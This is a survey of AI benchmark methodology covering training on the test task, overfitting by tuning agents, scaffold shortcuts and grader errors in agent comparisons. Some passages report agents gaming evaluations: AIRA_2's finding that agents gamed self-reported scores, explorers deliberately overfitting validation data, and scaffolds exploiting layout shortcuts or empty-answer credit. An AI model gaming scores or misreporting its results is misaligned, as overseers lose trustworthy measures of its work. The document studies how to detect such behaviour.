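GSM1k can reveal that a model has memorized old problems, but not that it has practised thousands of similar ones, because that practice helps equally with the new problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and distinguish it from contamination. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to the training text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. No test question needs to leak, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard the practice as misconduct. It is a problem only when comparing models, because some have had more of it than others.

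One study examined 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. These gains looked like progress in training methods.

To check, they gave every model the same extra training before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, leaving a small difference between the two groups that was not statistically significant.

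Two further experiments support their explanation. First, they gave the extra training only to a copy of each older model, and the copies outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had. When both then received more of the same training, the gap disappeared. Second, they used HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (unrelated to Chollet's puzzles), two question sets on which newer models had no advantage in the usual format. When the team put the same questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models outscored the older ones. Only the format had changed, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the difference.

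After the equal training, the rankings of models on both MMLU and GSM8K changed significantly, and certain model families no longer looked clearly better than others. For anyone who uses a leaderboard to choose between training methods, this is more serious than the gaps on GSM1k, because a secret test with the same format would have given the same misleading order.

However, someone who wants to use a model as it is should care about its score before the extra training, since 19 points on maths problems are useful however the model gained them. Equal training measures how good a model could become with practice, and it may erase a real advantage along with an artificial one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also point out that equal training requires a lot of computation and that suitable data may not exist for every task.

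The distinction applies to agents, whose developers now build large sets of practice tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 such tasks and compares each with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmark groups, including the airline and retail sections of τ²-bench. The comparison looks for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The check for meaning is needed because a search for matching text can miss paraphrased test questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier research. A training set could pass all these checks and still give one agent 1,535 practice tasks that a competing agent has not had. This unequal practice may be the largest source of unfairness in a comparison between a specialized agent and a general one, and testing on fresh tasks would not reduce it.

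### New work for coding agents

Fresh tests of agents often change more than the sample of tasks. In August 2025, METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, published results for an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that worked on real issues from software projects. The agent passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers in 38% of cases (±19 points). METR's reviewers read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge.

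The fall from 38% to zero comes from a stricter grader, not from unfamiliar tasks. If 15 out of 15 submissions fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 18%. Even so, the result shows that fresh coding tasks don't correct for lenient grading. A new benchmark that uses the same kind of automated tests as the old one will repeat its overestimate, and the two scores may agree closely even though both are too high.

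The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, applied the same general approach to science in *Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1*, which has 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 5, solved 30%, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. They deliberately chose technically demanding and time-consuming tasks, so a gap between this score and one on ordinary programming tasks can't be attributed to the change of field alone. A scientist's score on the same 70 tasks would help to show how much of the difficulty comes from the work itself.

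### New environments

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) notes that researchers commonly tested agents trained by trial and error in the same environments they had trained in, which hid how badly many of them transferred to new ones. In one demonstration, two agents looked equally general until the researchers moved the reward to other places, where only one of them still found it reliably.

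Some recent general agents do carry skills over to new environments. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that plays video games through the screen, keyboard and mouse. In a game absent from its training, with an unfamiliar suction device and a very different visual style, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes while people gave it instructions. It could also navigate AI-generated photorealistic scenes, although it had trained only in game and research environments. These demonstrations have no success rate, so they show that transfer is possible but not how much performance the agent lost.

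*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents GauntletBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks in five professional web applications that other benchmarks seldom include: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks depend heavily on vision, including following events over time, reading graphics and reasoning about three-dimensional shapes. The best agent in June 2026 succeeded on 19.1% of the tasks, while people who were not experts in these applications succeeded on more than 80%.

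The human result answers a common objection to low scores. If people without special training can do most of the tasks, the instructions must be clear enough, and the tasks cannot all be broken or require years of expertise. Of the tests considered here, GauntletBench has the strongest evidence that agents fail at work ordinary people can do.

It is less clear that unfamiliarity is the reason. Vysotskyi and colleagues changed both the applications and the abilities required, choosing abilities that existing benchmarks had neglected. An agent with poor three-dimensional vision would fail in the 3D modeller even after a month of practice. People find such tasks easy in any software, so their 80% score doesn't help decide whether agents fail because the applications are new or because they lack the abilities. Adding simple form-filling tasks to the same five applications would help. If agents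 did well on those, the new applications would not be the main obstacle. Each application has only 20 tasks, so a precise comparison would also need more tasks.

### Do narrow tests overfit more?

The costs of the different changes cannot go on a single scale, because only some of the experiments have a matching score on familiar material:

| What changed | Measured effect | Main alternative explanation |
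|---|---|---|
| New random sample from the same pool (Kaggle) | Usually no more than a point or two | Large tests with hidden answers |
| New images by the old recipe | Drops of 3 to 15 points, ranking almost unchanged | Harder images |
| New arithmetic problems by the old recipe | From no drop to about 8 points | Small differences in difficulty |
| Equal practice before the test | Leads of 7 and 19 points disappear, rankings change | Practice may also erase real advantages |
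| New scientific tasks for command-line agents | Best score 30%, cost unknown | Harder work |
| New applications and new abilities for web agents | Best score 19.1%, cost unknown | Weak vision |

In most of the careful studies, scores therefore fall only slightly on new samples, and the exceptions involve particular model families or a change in difficulty. Scores probably fall more in new environments, but estimating the drop from GauntletBench would require knowing what the same agents would score on equally difficult tasks in familiar applications.

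Recht and colleagues compared a narrower test with a broader one. They expected that models might have overfit more to CIFAR-10, since it is small enough for many more people to tune models on it, and that ImageNet models might be more robust because they had trained on more varied pictures. Neither expectation held. This counts against a simple rule that models overfit more to narrow tests, though in both tests a system names the object in a picture, and ImageNet is broader only in the kinds of object.

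The extra-training experiment suggests the opposite. The newer models led by 19 points on GSM8K, which tests one kind of problem, and by 7 points on MMLU, which covers a wide range of knowledge. Practice may well help more when a test is narrow. But the two tests also differ in format, and guessing scores 25% on average on MMLU's four-option questions, which leaves less room for improvement.

These results aren't enough to show that agents overfit to narrow benchmarks more than to broad ones. A direct experiment would take a narrow and a broad benchmark of the same age and size, build a new test to match each, and compare how much the scores of agents tuned to each benchmark drop on its new version. With 200 tasks in each of the four tests and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two drops would be about seven points, so only a difference of about 14 points or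 more would be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 1,600 tasks in each test, or 6,400 in total.

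## Experiments in which AI agents tune a system to a benchmark

An experiment that large would also need people to spend months tuning agents to both benchmarks, and no two teams would do it the same way. AI agents can now do this kind of tuning. Researchers can choose exactly what feedback a tuning agent gets. They can then start again with a fresh copy that has no information from the first run, which they can't do with a human developer who has already studied the test.

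Two 2026 experiments with such agents seem to disagree. Bertran and colleagues had agents tune machine-learning models against the same test data for up to several hundred rounds and found almost no overfitting. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, had agents tune scaffolds and found gains that shrank when the same tasks came in a different format. (This is a different team from the one behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.)

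### Passing a strategy through a short message

In the first experiment, an "explorer" agent edits a training script, trains a model and asks for its score on a validation set, the data used to choose between versions. The explorer can't see the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues keep a separate holdout set to check the results. The eight datasets include census records, images and text, and most have between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples.

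Each time the explorer sets a new record, another agent compresses the explorer's strategy into a message of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent, the "reproducer", gets the message and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code. A typical message gives the type of model and a few settings, such as the learning rate and batch size.

A sound recipe should fit into such a message and work for anyone who follows it. An advantage that depends on the quirks of 5,000 specific examples won't fit, so anyone reproducing the result from the message should lose that advantage.

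The theory behind this adapts the bound for candidates fixed in advance, which normally fails once scores guide the next attempt. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are at most V^(B+1) messages of up to B tokens. Someone could in principle list them all before seeing any validation data. Whatever message the search eventually produces is already on that list, so the list can take the place of the candidates. With n validation examples and an accepted chance of error d, the margin is

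ε = √( ((B + 1) × ln V + ln(2/d)) / (2n) )

This is a description-length bound, because it depends on the length of the message needed to describe the result, not on how many versions the explorer tried. For 32 tokens, d = 0.05 and an assumed vocabulary of 100,000, the margin is 6 points with 50,000 examples, 20 points with 5,000 and 98 points with 200. The bound is loose, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge, because it allows for every possible string of 32 tokens, although the messages use a small technical vocabulary. It applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

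The experimental results are therefore more informative than the guarantee. The explorers set 41 records. Reproducers given 32-token messages came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, on 38 of them. The three failures were all in image classification. Reproducers given a blank message did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the messages carried useful information. In a language-modelling test, 16-token messages were enough, but performance fell sharply with eight tokens.

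### The one-bit ladder

Bertran and colleagues also limited what the explorer could learn. They adapted the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards. The original updates a contestant's score only when a new submission beats the contestant's previous best, and it publishes a rounded number. The 2026 version gives only a yes or a no:

1. Before the search, the evaluator sets a maximum number of submissions (50 here) and of improvements (seven).
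2. The explorer submits a model, and the evaluator scores it privately on the validation set.
3. If the score beats the current record, the evaluator stores the new record and replies "improved". Otherwise the record stays and the reply is "not improved".
4. The explorer uses the reply to decide what to try next.
5. The search ends when it reaches either limit.

The explorer's choices can depend on the validation data only through this string of replies, so the evaluator can count the possible strings. The first submission always counts as an improvement. By the seventh improvement, the other six could have occurred at any of the remaining 49 submissions, which gives C(49, 6), or about 14 million, possibilities. That sounds like a lot, but the margin depends on the logarithm of the number. With 95% confidence for all seven records together, the margins in percentage points are:

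| Validation items | First record | Seventh record |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 11.9 | 23.5 |
| 50 | 23.7 | 47.0 |

Only the first row matches the experiment. The other two apply the same formula to benchmark sizes that agent developers often use. On 200 tasks, an agent whose true score is 37% could set a seventh record of 60% without violating the guarantee. The actual error would probably be much smaller, but the guarantee can't establish that.

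On all eight datasets, explorers that received one-bit replies did at least as well on the holdout as explorers that saw full scores, so much of the useful feedback seems to be coarse. For the five classification datasets, a tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and holdout were at most 1.9 points.

Replacing scores with yes-or-no replies is not enough without the two limits, because a contestant can still work out a 200-question answer key by changing one answer at a time. With a limit of seven improvements, this method raises the score by only six questions, or three points, before the search ends.

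Extra accounts also weaken the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if a contestant holds M accounts, keeping a Ladder leaderboard's error within ε takes a number of test items roughly proportional to M/ε³. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as many items as one, and halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many.

### Giving the explorer the answers

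The test would be worthless if short messages reproduced every result, good or bad, so Bertran and colleagues tried to make the explorers overfit. They showed the explorers the validation examples and answers, and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For some datasets they also added wrong labels or made the validation set much smaller. In CIFAR-10, for example, they cut it from 5,000 images to 200.

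The explorers responded by training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents then tried to reproduce each checkpoint from a message of up to 128 tokens. Bertran and colleagues raised an alarm whenever the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
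| Validation result inflated by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Smaller gap or none | 6 | 58 |

The alarm flagged every inflated result (100% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity). This was an easy case, though, because the explorers had trained on data that the reproducers didn't have, so the reproducers could hardly have matched them. Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle form of overuse. A checkpoint with a 9% gap also counts as honest in this table, though a gap of that size could decide first place on a close leaderboard.

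The method also assumes that the agents know nothing about the validation data beyond what the experiment shows them. This assumption could fail if a language model memorized part of a well-known dataset in training. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorers improved gradually and that very short messages failed, which are both evidence against memorization, but they recommend newly collected data as a better check.

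### Tuning scaffolds on a few dozen tasks

Agent developers seldom have 5,000 validation tasks, and experiments with fewer tasks seem to produce worse results. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for tuning a scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Automated tuning had raised scores when the paper tested scaffolds on the same tasks used to tune them. On the 34 new tasks, score changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.2. These results show no sign of a real gain, though a test this small could miss one of a few points.

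Tuning can also make a system worse on new tasks. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, Zhu and colleagues ran a method called Meta-Harness, which picks the scaffold with the best score on the tuning tasks. The best of nine candidates scored 84.4% on 30 tuning questions, compared with 81.1% for the initial scaffold. On 45 new questions, it scored 9.8 points below the initial scaffold (95% interval 2.7 to 16.9 points). The edits probably included rules that suited the 30 tuning questions but lowered accuracy on others, because if luck alone had produced the lead, the two scaffolds should have done about equally well on new questions.

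*AIRA_2* (2026) cites Toledo and colleagues, who found that agents' medal rate in MLE-bench's Kaggle competitions would rise by 9 to 13 points if their final entries were chosen by test score instead of validation score. Some of this gap arises because choosing by test score favors entries that did well on the test by luck. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to agents gaming the scores they report themselves, and partly to using the same validation data for both the search and the final choice.

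These agents often get more detailed feedback than Bertran's explorers did. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), each failure report included the correct identifiers, so a higher score could come from a better algorithm or from memorized answers. The second study removed the identifiers from the reports and tested the final programs on 107 hidden items.

Small samples and detailed feedback are enough to explain why the scaffold experiments showed more overfitting than Bertran and colleagues, who found very little. A larger holdout would measure overfitting more precisely. *HarnessCompass* (2026), for example, tunes scaffolds on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tests them on the other 450. But all 500 tasks share the same format, which a scaffold can also exploit.

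### Shortcuts that also work on new tasks

OfficeQA is a benchmark of questions about US Treasury bulletins. About 58% of its questions mention a scale such as millions, and 95% of the lines that state a unit come immediately before a table. A scaffold could therefore include a rule to look for units on the line above each table. The rule would help on held-out questions, because they use the same documents, but might fail if someone converted the bulletins to text differently. Zhu and colleagues set out to find benchmark-wide shortcuts of this kind.

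They don't treat every adaptation to a benchmark as a shortcut. An instruction to keep track of the unit of every number is legitimate, because the task requires it. In a multiple-choice test, writing the answer so that the grader can read it is also legitimate, but choosing option C because it is often correct is not. Shuffling the options would remove the advantage without changing the questions. Their method, CHASE, looks for changes of this kind automatically:

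1. An agent called the Proposer edits the scaffold to raise the score on a set of tuning tasks. The language model stays the same.
2. A second agent, the Challenger, proposes changes to the protocol that might wipe out the gain, such as new file names or a different format for search results.
3. A program checks that the questions, answers, available information, tools and scoring are unchanged, and that the new protocol doesn't depend on particular tasks.
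4. The team tests the most promising change on other tasks. If it removes enough of the gain, it goes into an archive.
5. Later scaffolds may lose at most five points of their gain under any change in the archive.

After the last round, the team tests the final scaffold on tasks that neither agent has used.

A new format could make the tasks harder for any scaffold, so a lower score alone proves little. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure how much of the improvement over the initial scaffold disappears:

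loss of gain = (tuned − initial, original protocol) − (tuned − initial, changed protocol)

If both scaffolds drop by ten points, the loss of gain is zero. If only the tuned one drops, it is ten.

### The result on SWE-Bench Pro

The team applied this to 51 hard tasks from a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro and kept 21 of them for the final test. They compared CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a method that accepts an edit only if it passes checks on quality and performance. The changed protocol put tags around the problem description and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output, but kept all the information.

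| Scaffold | Original protocol | Changed protocol | Original gain | Gain after the change | Loss of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 56.19 | 57.14 | – | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 64.76 | 60.95 | 8.57 | 3.81 | 4.76 |
| CHASE | 67.62 | 67.62 | 11.43 | 10.48 | 0.95 |

HarnessEvolve loses more than half of its gain and CHASE loses less than a tenth, but the difference between these losses is only four attempts. Each scaffold made 105 attempts under each protocol, five at each of the 21 tasks. HarnessEvolve's loss of 4.76 points equals five attempts, and CHASE's loss of 0.95 points equals one. The confidence intervals for the differences in score between the two methods include zero.

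Results from the search were even less stable. The same change in format increased an earlier CHASE scaffold's gain by 16 points on one set of ten tasks and reduced it by 16 points on another. CHASE also had an advantage in the final comparison, because its scaffold had already had to keep its gain under this change, while HarnessEvolve's tuning had not included it.

The paper also proves a guarantee about shortcuts in general, but the guarantee is too weak to help with so few tasks. For an archive of two protocols and 95% confidence, its margin for the loss of gain is about 68 points on 76 tasks and more than 100 points on 21 tasks. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 14,000 tasks.

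### Known shortcuts and real documents

Syn-Ledger allows a more precise test, because Zhu and colleagues built the shortcuts into it themselves. Each of its 320 arithmetic tasks comes with twelve ledger documents, two of which contain the necessary figures. In the original version, those two tend to have short file names, sit in shallow folders and appear early in search results, and they share two other features of this kind. A neutral version removes the connection between these features and the right documents. On the 208 final tasks, the results were:

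| Scaffold | Original version | Neutral version | Original gain | Gain on the neutral version | Loss of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9 | 15.2 | – | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 | 5.3 | 23.1 | −17.8 |

The strongest evidence in the paper is that HarnessEvolve leads by six points on the original version but trails by 20 on the neutral one. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Anyone who chose a scaffold by the published score would pick the one that does much worse without the shortcuts. New tasks in the original format would have led to the same choice, because the scores in the first column already come from new tasks.

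In the first row, the initial scaffold, which nobody had tuned to Syn-Ledger, scores 67 points lower without the shortcuts. Loss of gain doesn't include this drop because it counts only what tuning added. An agent could therefore depend heavily on a shortcut from the start and still have a loss of gain of zero.

Part of the fall may have little to do with cheating. An agent can open files only six times per task and sees three records each time, so it can't read all twelve documents. Finding the right two is harder without helpful file names and search positions. Using file names would be sensible in an office where they are reliable.

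On OfficeQA, the first tuned scaffold gained 8.2 points over the initial one on 49 tuning questions. When the Challenger changed the field names and nesting of the search results, the tuned scaffold scored 5.1 points below the initial one. On 24 other questions, the change reduced the tuned scaffold's gain by 14 points. The Challenger's hypothesis was that the scaffold relied on where the bulletins print units and notes. Zhu and colleagues later moved the units and notes as well, and the scaffold's average score didn't change. It remains unclear why the scaffold was sensitive to the format.

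The final OfficeQA test, with 76 questions, doesn't show that CHASE is better at avoiding shortcuts. When the format changed, HarnessEvolve's gain rose from 1.3 to 2.6 points instead of shrinking, and CHASE's rose from 0.9 to 3.5. All these gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

Two further tests went beyond the archive. CHASE's 0.9-point gain disappeared when the team reversed the columns in the tables, a change CHASE had not used in tuning. On 90 questions about a separate set of documents, CHASE scored 30.4%, the initial scaffold 27.0% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%. CHASE's 6.3-point lead over HarnessEvolve, the other tuned scaffold, is probably real, though its interval runs from 0.4 to 12.6 points. Its lead over the initial scaffold could be chance.

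### Why the two experiments don't conflict

Bertran and colleagues tested whether a result depends on the particular examples in a validation set, while Zhu and colleagues tested whether it depends on a regularity that all the examples share. A system can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, the instruction "Look for units above the table" fits into 32 tokens, so a reproducer could follow it and get the same score. The description-length bound would also hold, because it applies to new examples from the same source, which would have their units in the same place.

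Successfully reproducing a strategy from a short message is therefore evidence against memorized answers, but it can't rule out shortcuts that work across the whole benchmark. Changing the protocol can expose those shortcuts but can miss memorized answers. For example, changing the file names won't affect a lookup table in the scaffold that recognizes questions by their wording, and only new questions will expose it. CHASE uses both new tasks and changed protocols for this reason.

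| Source of a high score | Short message or new tasks | Protocol change on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to particular tasks | Exposes it | Can miss it |
| A rule that relies on the document layout | Can miss it | Exposes it if the layout changes |
| A grader that gives credit for empty answers | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row shows a serious gap. CHASE keeps the scoring fixed so that scores remain comparable. An agent that earns points with empty responses would therefore keep them under every new protocol. The Challenger can also make only the kinds of change that the researchers allow. On SWE-Bench Pro it had two, which it could use separately or together. Bertran and colleagues tested conventional machine-learning models on large datasets. They did not test a scaffold tuned on 50 tasks by someone who reads the log of every failure, which is closer to how people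 develop agents.

Both experiments tuned a system to one benchmark at a time, so neither varied the breadth of the benchmark. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tunes one scaffold on five benchmarks from different domains at once, measures the effect on held-out tasks, and then tries the scaffold on five other benchmarks. This design could test whether breadth itself helps if researchers also tuned a second scaffold on the same number of tasks from a single benchmark and compared both scaffolds on the five other benchmarks.

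## Head-to-head comparisons of general and specialized agents

The tuning experiments compared scaffolds that started from the same code. Someone choosing an agent for an airline's customer service instead needs to compare a scaffold written for that job with a general one on the same tasks. If the general agent scores lower, the difference is the performance lost by using a general agent. Estimates of this loss range from zero to almost twenty points, partly because the agents differ and partly because some tests suit one of the two agents better.

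### Chat turns, clicks and shell commands

τ-bench sends the agent a customer's message or a tool's output and accepts a message or a tool call in return. WebArena accepts clicks, keystrokes and scrolling, and Terminal-Bench accepts shell commands. The ICLR post *Ready For General Agents?* points out that these conventions are incompatible. A web agent has no way to talk to a customer, and a chat agent can't click on anything. Before one agent can take all three tests, someone has to write an adapter for each.

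That person also has to supply whatever the benchmark leaves out. SWE-bench describes the bugs to fix, but it has no standard instructions on how to work, how the fix will be checked or what form to submit it in. Every team writes its own, so two agents with SWE-bench scores may have worked from different instructions. τ-bench has instructions, but only in its reference agent's prompt. That prompt combines the requirement to follow the airline's policy with rules specific to that agent's design, such as a ban on combining a message with a tool call and a requirement to produce valid JSON (a structured text format).

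A general agent that works by writing short programs could look up a reservation, cancel it, book a new flight and write to the customer in a single program. Unlike the developer of a scaffold written for τ-bench, whoever connects this agent to the benchmark must decide whether the rule about turns belongs to the task or only to the reference agent. Keeping the rule forces the agent to work in a way it wasn't designed for, but dropping it means the agent takes a different test from its competitors.

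A benchmark's instructions can also contradict the scaffold's. Under AssistantBench's instructions, an agent that can't find the information should submit an empty answer. The scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used on it had instructions to give an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models then submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked wrong.

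The post's five levels of agent evaluation differ in the comparisons they allow:

| Level | Examples | What evaluators can compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Skills, tested with text prompts | GSM8K | Models |
| 2. One interactive domain | τ-bench, WebArena | Models or agents adapted to that domain |
| 3. Shared harness | HAL | Models in several domains, or domain agents within one |
| 4. Shared protocol | BrowserGym (web), Harbor (command line) | Any agents that can use the protocol |
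| 5. Each agent's own way of interacting | None when the post appeared | Any agents |

A fourth-level test still suits some agents better than others. According to the post, evaluators can't use Harbor's command line to test Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as its developers intended, because the agent is built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Requiring MCP everywhere would create a similar problem. Of the five agent frameworks the post lists as supporting MCP's tools, only one also supports its data resources, and only one supports its prompt templates.

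### An agent that went ungraded half the time

HAL ran its general scaffold and several specialized ones with the same models. CORE-Agent beat the general scaffold in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard. SWE-agent, a scaffold for editing code repositories, beat the general scaffold in 11 of 12 runs on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that general scaffolds are substantially less accurate than specialized ones.

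On HAL's airline leaderboard, the general scaffold trailed Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for τ-bench, by 13 points, but *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the grader. The 13-point figure covers nine models and the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database.

τ-bench calculates a reward only when an episode formally ends. That happens when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with the stop signal. HAL's general scaffold runs its own loop until it has finished, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, and no further step follows. The grader never runs, and the record shows a reward of zero, as it would for a failure. Only 51% of the general scaffold's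 episodes reached the grader, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling.

Liu could correct this without running any agent, because HAL publishes its logs. He extracted the agent's own tool calls, replayed them in the version of τ-bench that HAL had used, and applied the benchmark's reward rule to the result. The general scaffold's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling barely moved, and the 13-point gap became a tie. In percentages, the results by model are:

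| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | General, published | General, all graded | General's lead after re-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 52 | 60 | +11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 32 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 37 | 50 | −1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38 | 17 | 37 | −1 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 34 | 43 | −1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 | −2 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 18 | 38 | −3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31 | 10 | 24 | −7 |
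| o3 | 49 | 20 | 38 | −11 |

The general scaffold still trails for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but by three points or less for five of them. Each of its scores is based on 40 to 82 episodes, so the standard error of a difference in one row is roughly 8 to 11 points. The overall shift is much better established than the order of the two scaffolds for any one model.

A lenient scoring rule also explains much of the tie. Most of the general scaffold's gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. An agent that gave up could pass these tasks, like the refusal tasks, because it would leave the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the general scaffold's score rises only from 0.28 to 0.33. Those extra passes are genuine, because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 episodes.

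Tool-Calling also earned points on the read-only tasks under the same rule, so the corrected comparison treats the two scaffolds equally. However, the comparison is weaker evidence that they are equally good at customer service. Comparing them only on tasks that require changing data would be more informative. The scaffolds also had different step limits, and Tool-Calling had the airline's policy in its prompt, while the general agent had to open a file to read it.

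The replay seems to undercount the general scaffold's passes. When Liu tested it on episodes that the grader had already scored, it reproduced 97% of Tool-Calling's rewards but only 84% of the general scaffold's. Almost all of the general scaffold's mismatches were passes that the replay counted as failures.

HAL's maintainers reproduced the error on their own archive within five weeks of Liu's report. The leaderboard now lists the general scaffold's airline scores as lower bounds that aren't directly comparable with Tool-Calling's scores. The archived scores haven't changed.

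Liu also found that HAL's logging system counted some model calls twice. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of the 134 runs Liu checked, and correct in 46. This error affects HAL's claims about cost, such as Kapoor and colleagues' report that the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons with CORE-Agent and SWE-agent. The doubling depended on the scaffold and the model's provider. If it affected only one side of a comparison, it could reverse the order of any two agents whose true costs differ by less than a factor of two.

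Liu re-graded neither CORE-Bench Hard nor SWE-bench, so the specialized scaffolds' leads there are unchanged. If each run were a coin toss, the specialized scaffold would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time, and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. The runs aren't fully independent, since they share tasks and some use the same model at different reasoning settings, but the SWE-bench result would still be hard to explain by luck.

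### A smaller price in other comparisons

SWE-agent's lead nearly disappears against a different general scaffold. The ICLR post compares it with mini-SWE-agent, which it classes as independent of any domain. Both used Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified:

| Scaffold | Score | Cost per task | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 67% | about $2.50 | 4,161 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 65% | $0.37 | 131 |

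The two-point gap on this benchmark amounts to ten tasks out of 500 and could easily be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the same benchmark and found that scores from single runs can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

This comparison avoids the usual problem of agents running on different models, but mini-SWE-agent may not be a general agent. Although it is simpler than SWE-agent, a simple scaffold isn't necessarily a general one, and a good score on bug fixes can't show that it would also work in customer service. If it does count as general, the performance lost by using a general scaffold for software work depends heavily on which one the evaluators choose, and HAL's may just have been a weak one for code.

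The post's other example is AstaBench, a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Asta-v0, a specialized system with more than 13,000 lines of code, scored 53% at $3.40 per task. A general agent with 358 lines of code, using the ReAct design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 44% at $0.31 per task. The general agent ran on GPT-5 and the specialized system on a mixture of five older models, so the nine-point gap is not a good estimate of how much performance is lost by using a general agent. The gap might well be larger if both used the same models.

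The general agent costs one-eleventh as much as Asta-v0, but that saving is hard to turn into accuracy. A user could run it eleven times for the same price, but would then have to recognize the best answer. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found that with more attempts, agents are more likely to produce at least one correct answer but often fail to choose it.

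Specialization doesn't guarantee a high score. On AstaBench's literature tasks, the general agent scored 53%, below Asta-v0's 62% but far above two specialized tools, Asta's Paper Finder (21%) and OpenAI's Deep Research (19%).

Scaffolds may also matter less than single runs suggest. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), by Liu and Zhongyi Han, tests seven models in three coding scaffolds and compares switching scaffolds with rerunning the same one. No scaffold led consistently, and according to Liu, switching changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning did. The scaffolds differed much more in how many tokens they used. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with which one scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

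The same paper cites results from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. With the model fixed, the scores of five scaffolds spanned 4.9 points. With the scaffold fixed, the scores of twelve models spanned 16.8 points. Twelve results usually span a wider range than five, but if both sets are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation between models is still about 2.4 times that between scaffolds. When a comparison changes the model along with the scaffold, as the AstaBench one does, readers can therefore easily mistake a difference between models for a performance loss caused by generality.

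### Every tool at once

A general assistant must be ready for requests from any domain, which may lower its score even with an excellent scaffold. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues built General AgentBench from 496 tasks in seven existing benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Each of ten models took the tasks twice, first with only the tools for the relevant domain and then with the tools for every domain in a single list. In the second condition, the agent must work out which kind of task it has, and it may call a coding tool for a search task.

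| Model | Average with domain tools | Average with all tools | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −9.5% |

All ten models lost accuracy on average, by 7% to 31% of their original score. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank from 12.5 points to 2.1, so a buyer using the domain tests to choose a general assistant would have overestimated the difference between the two.

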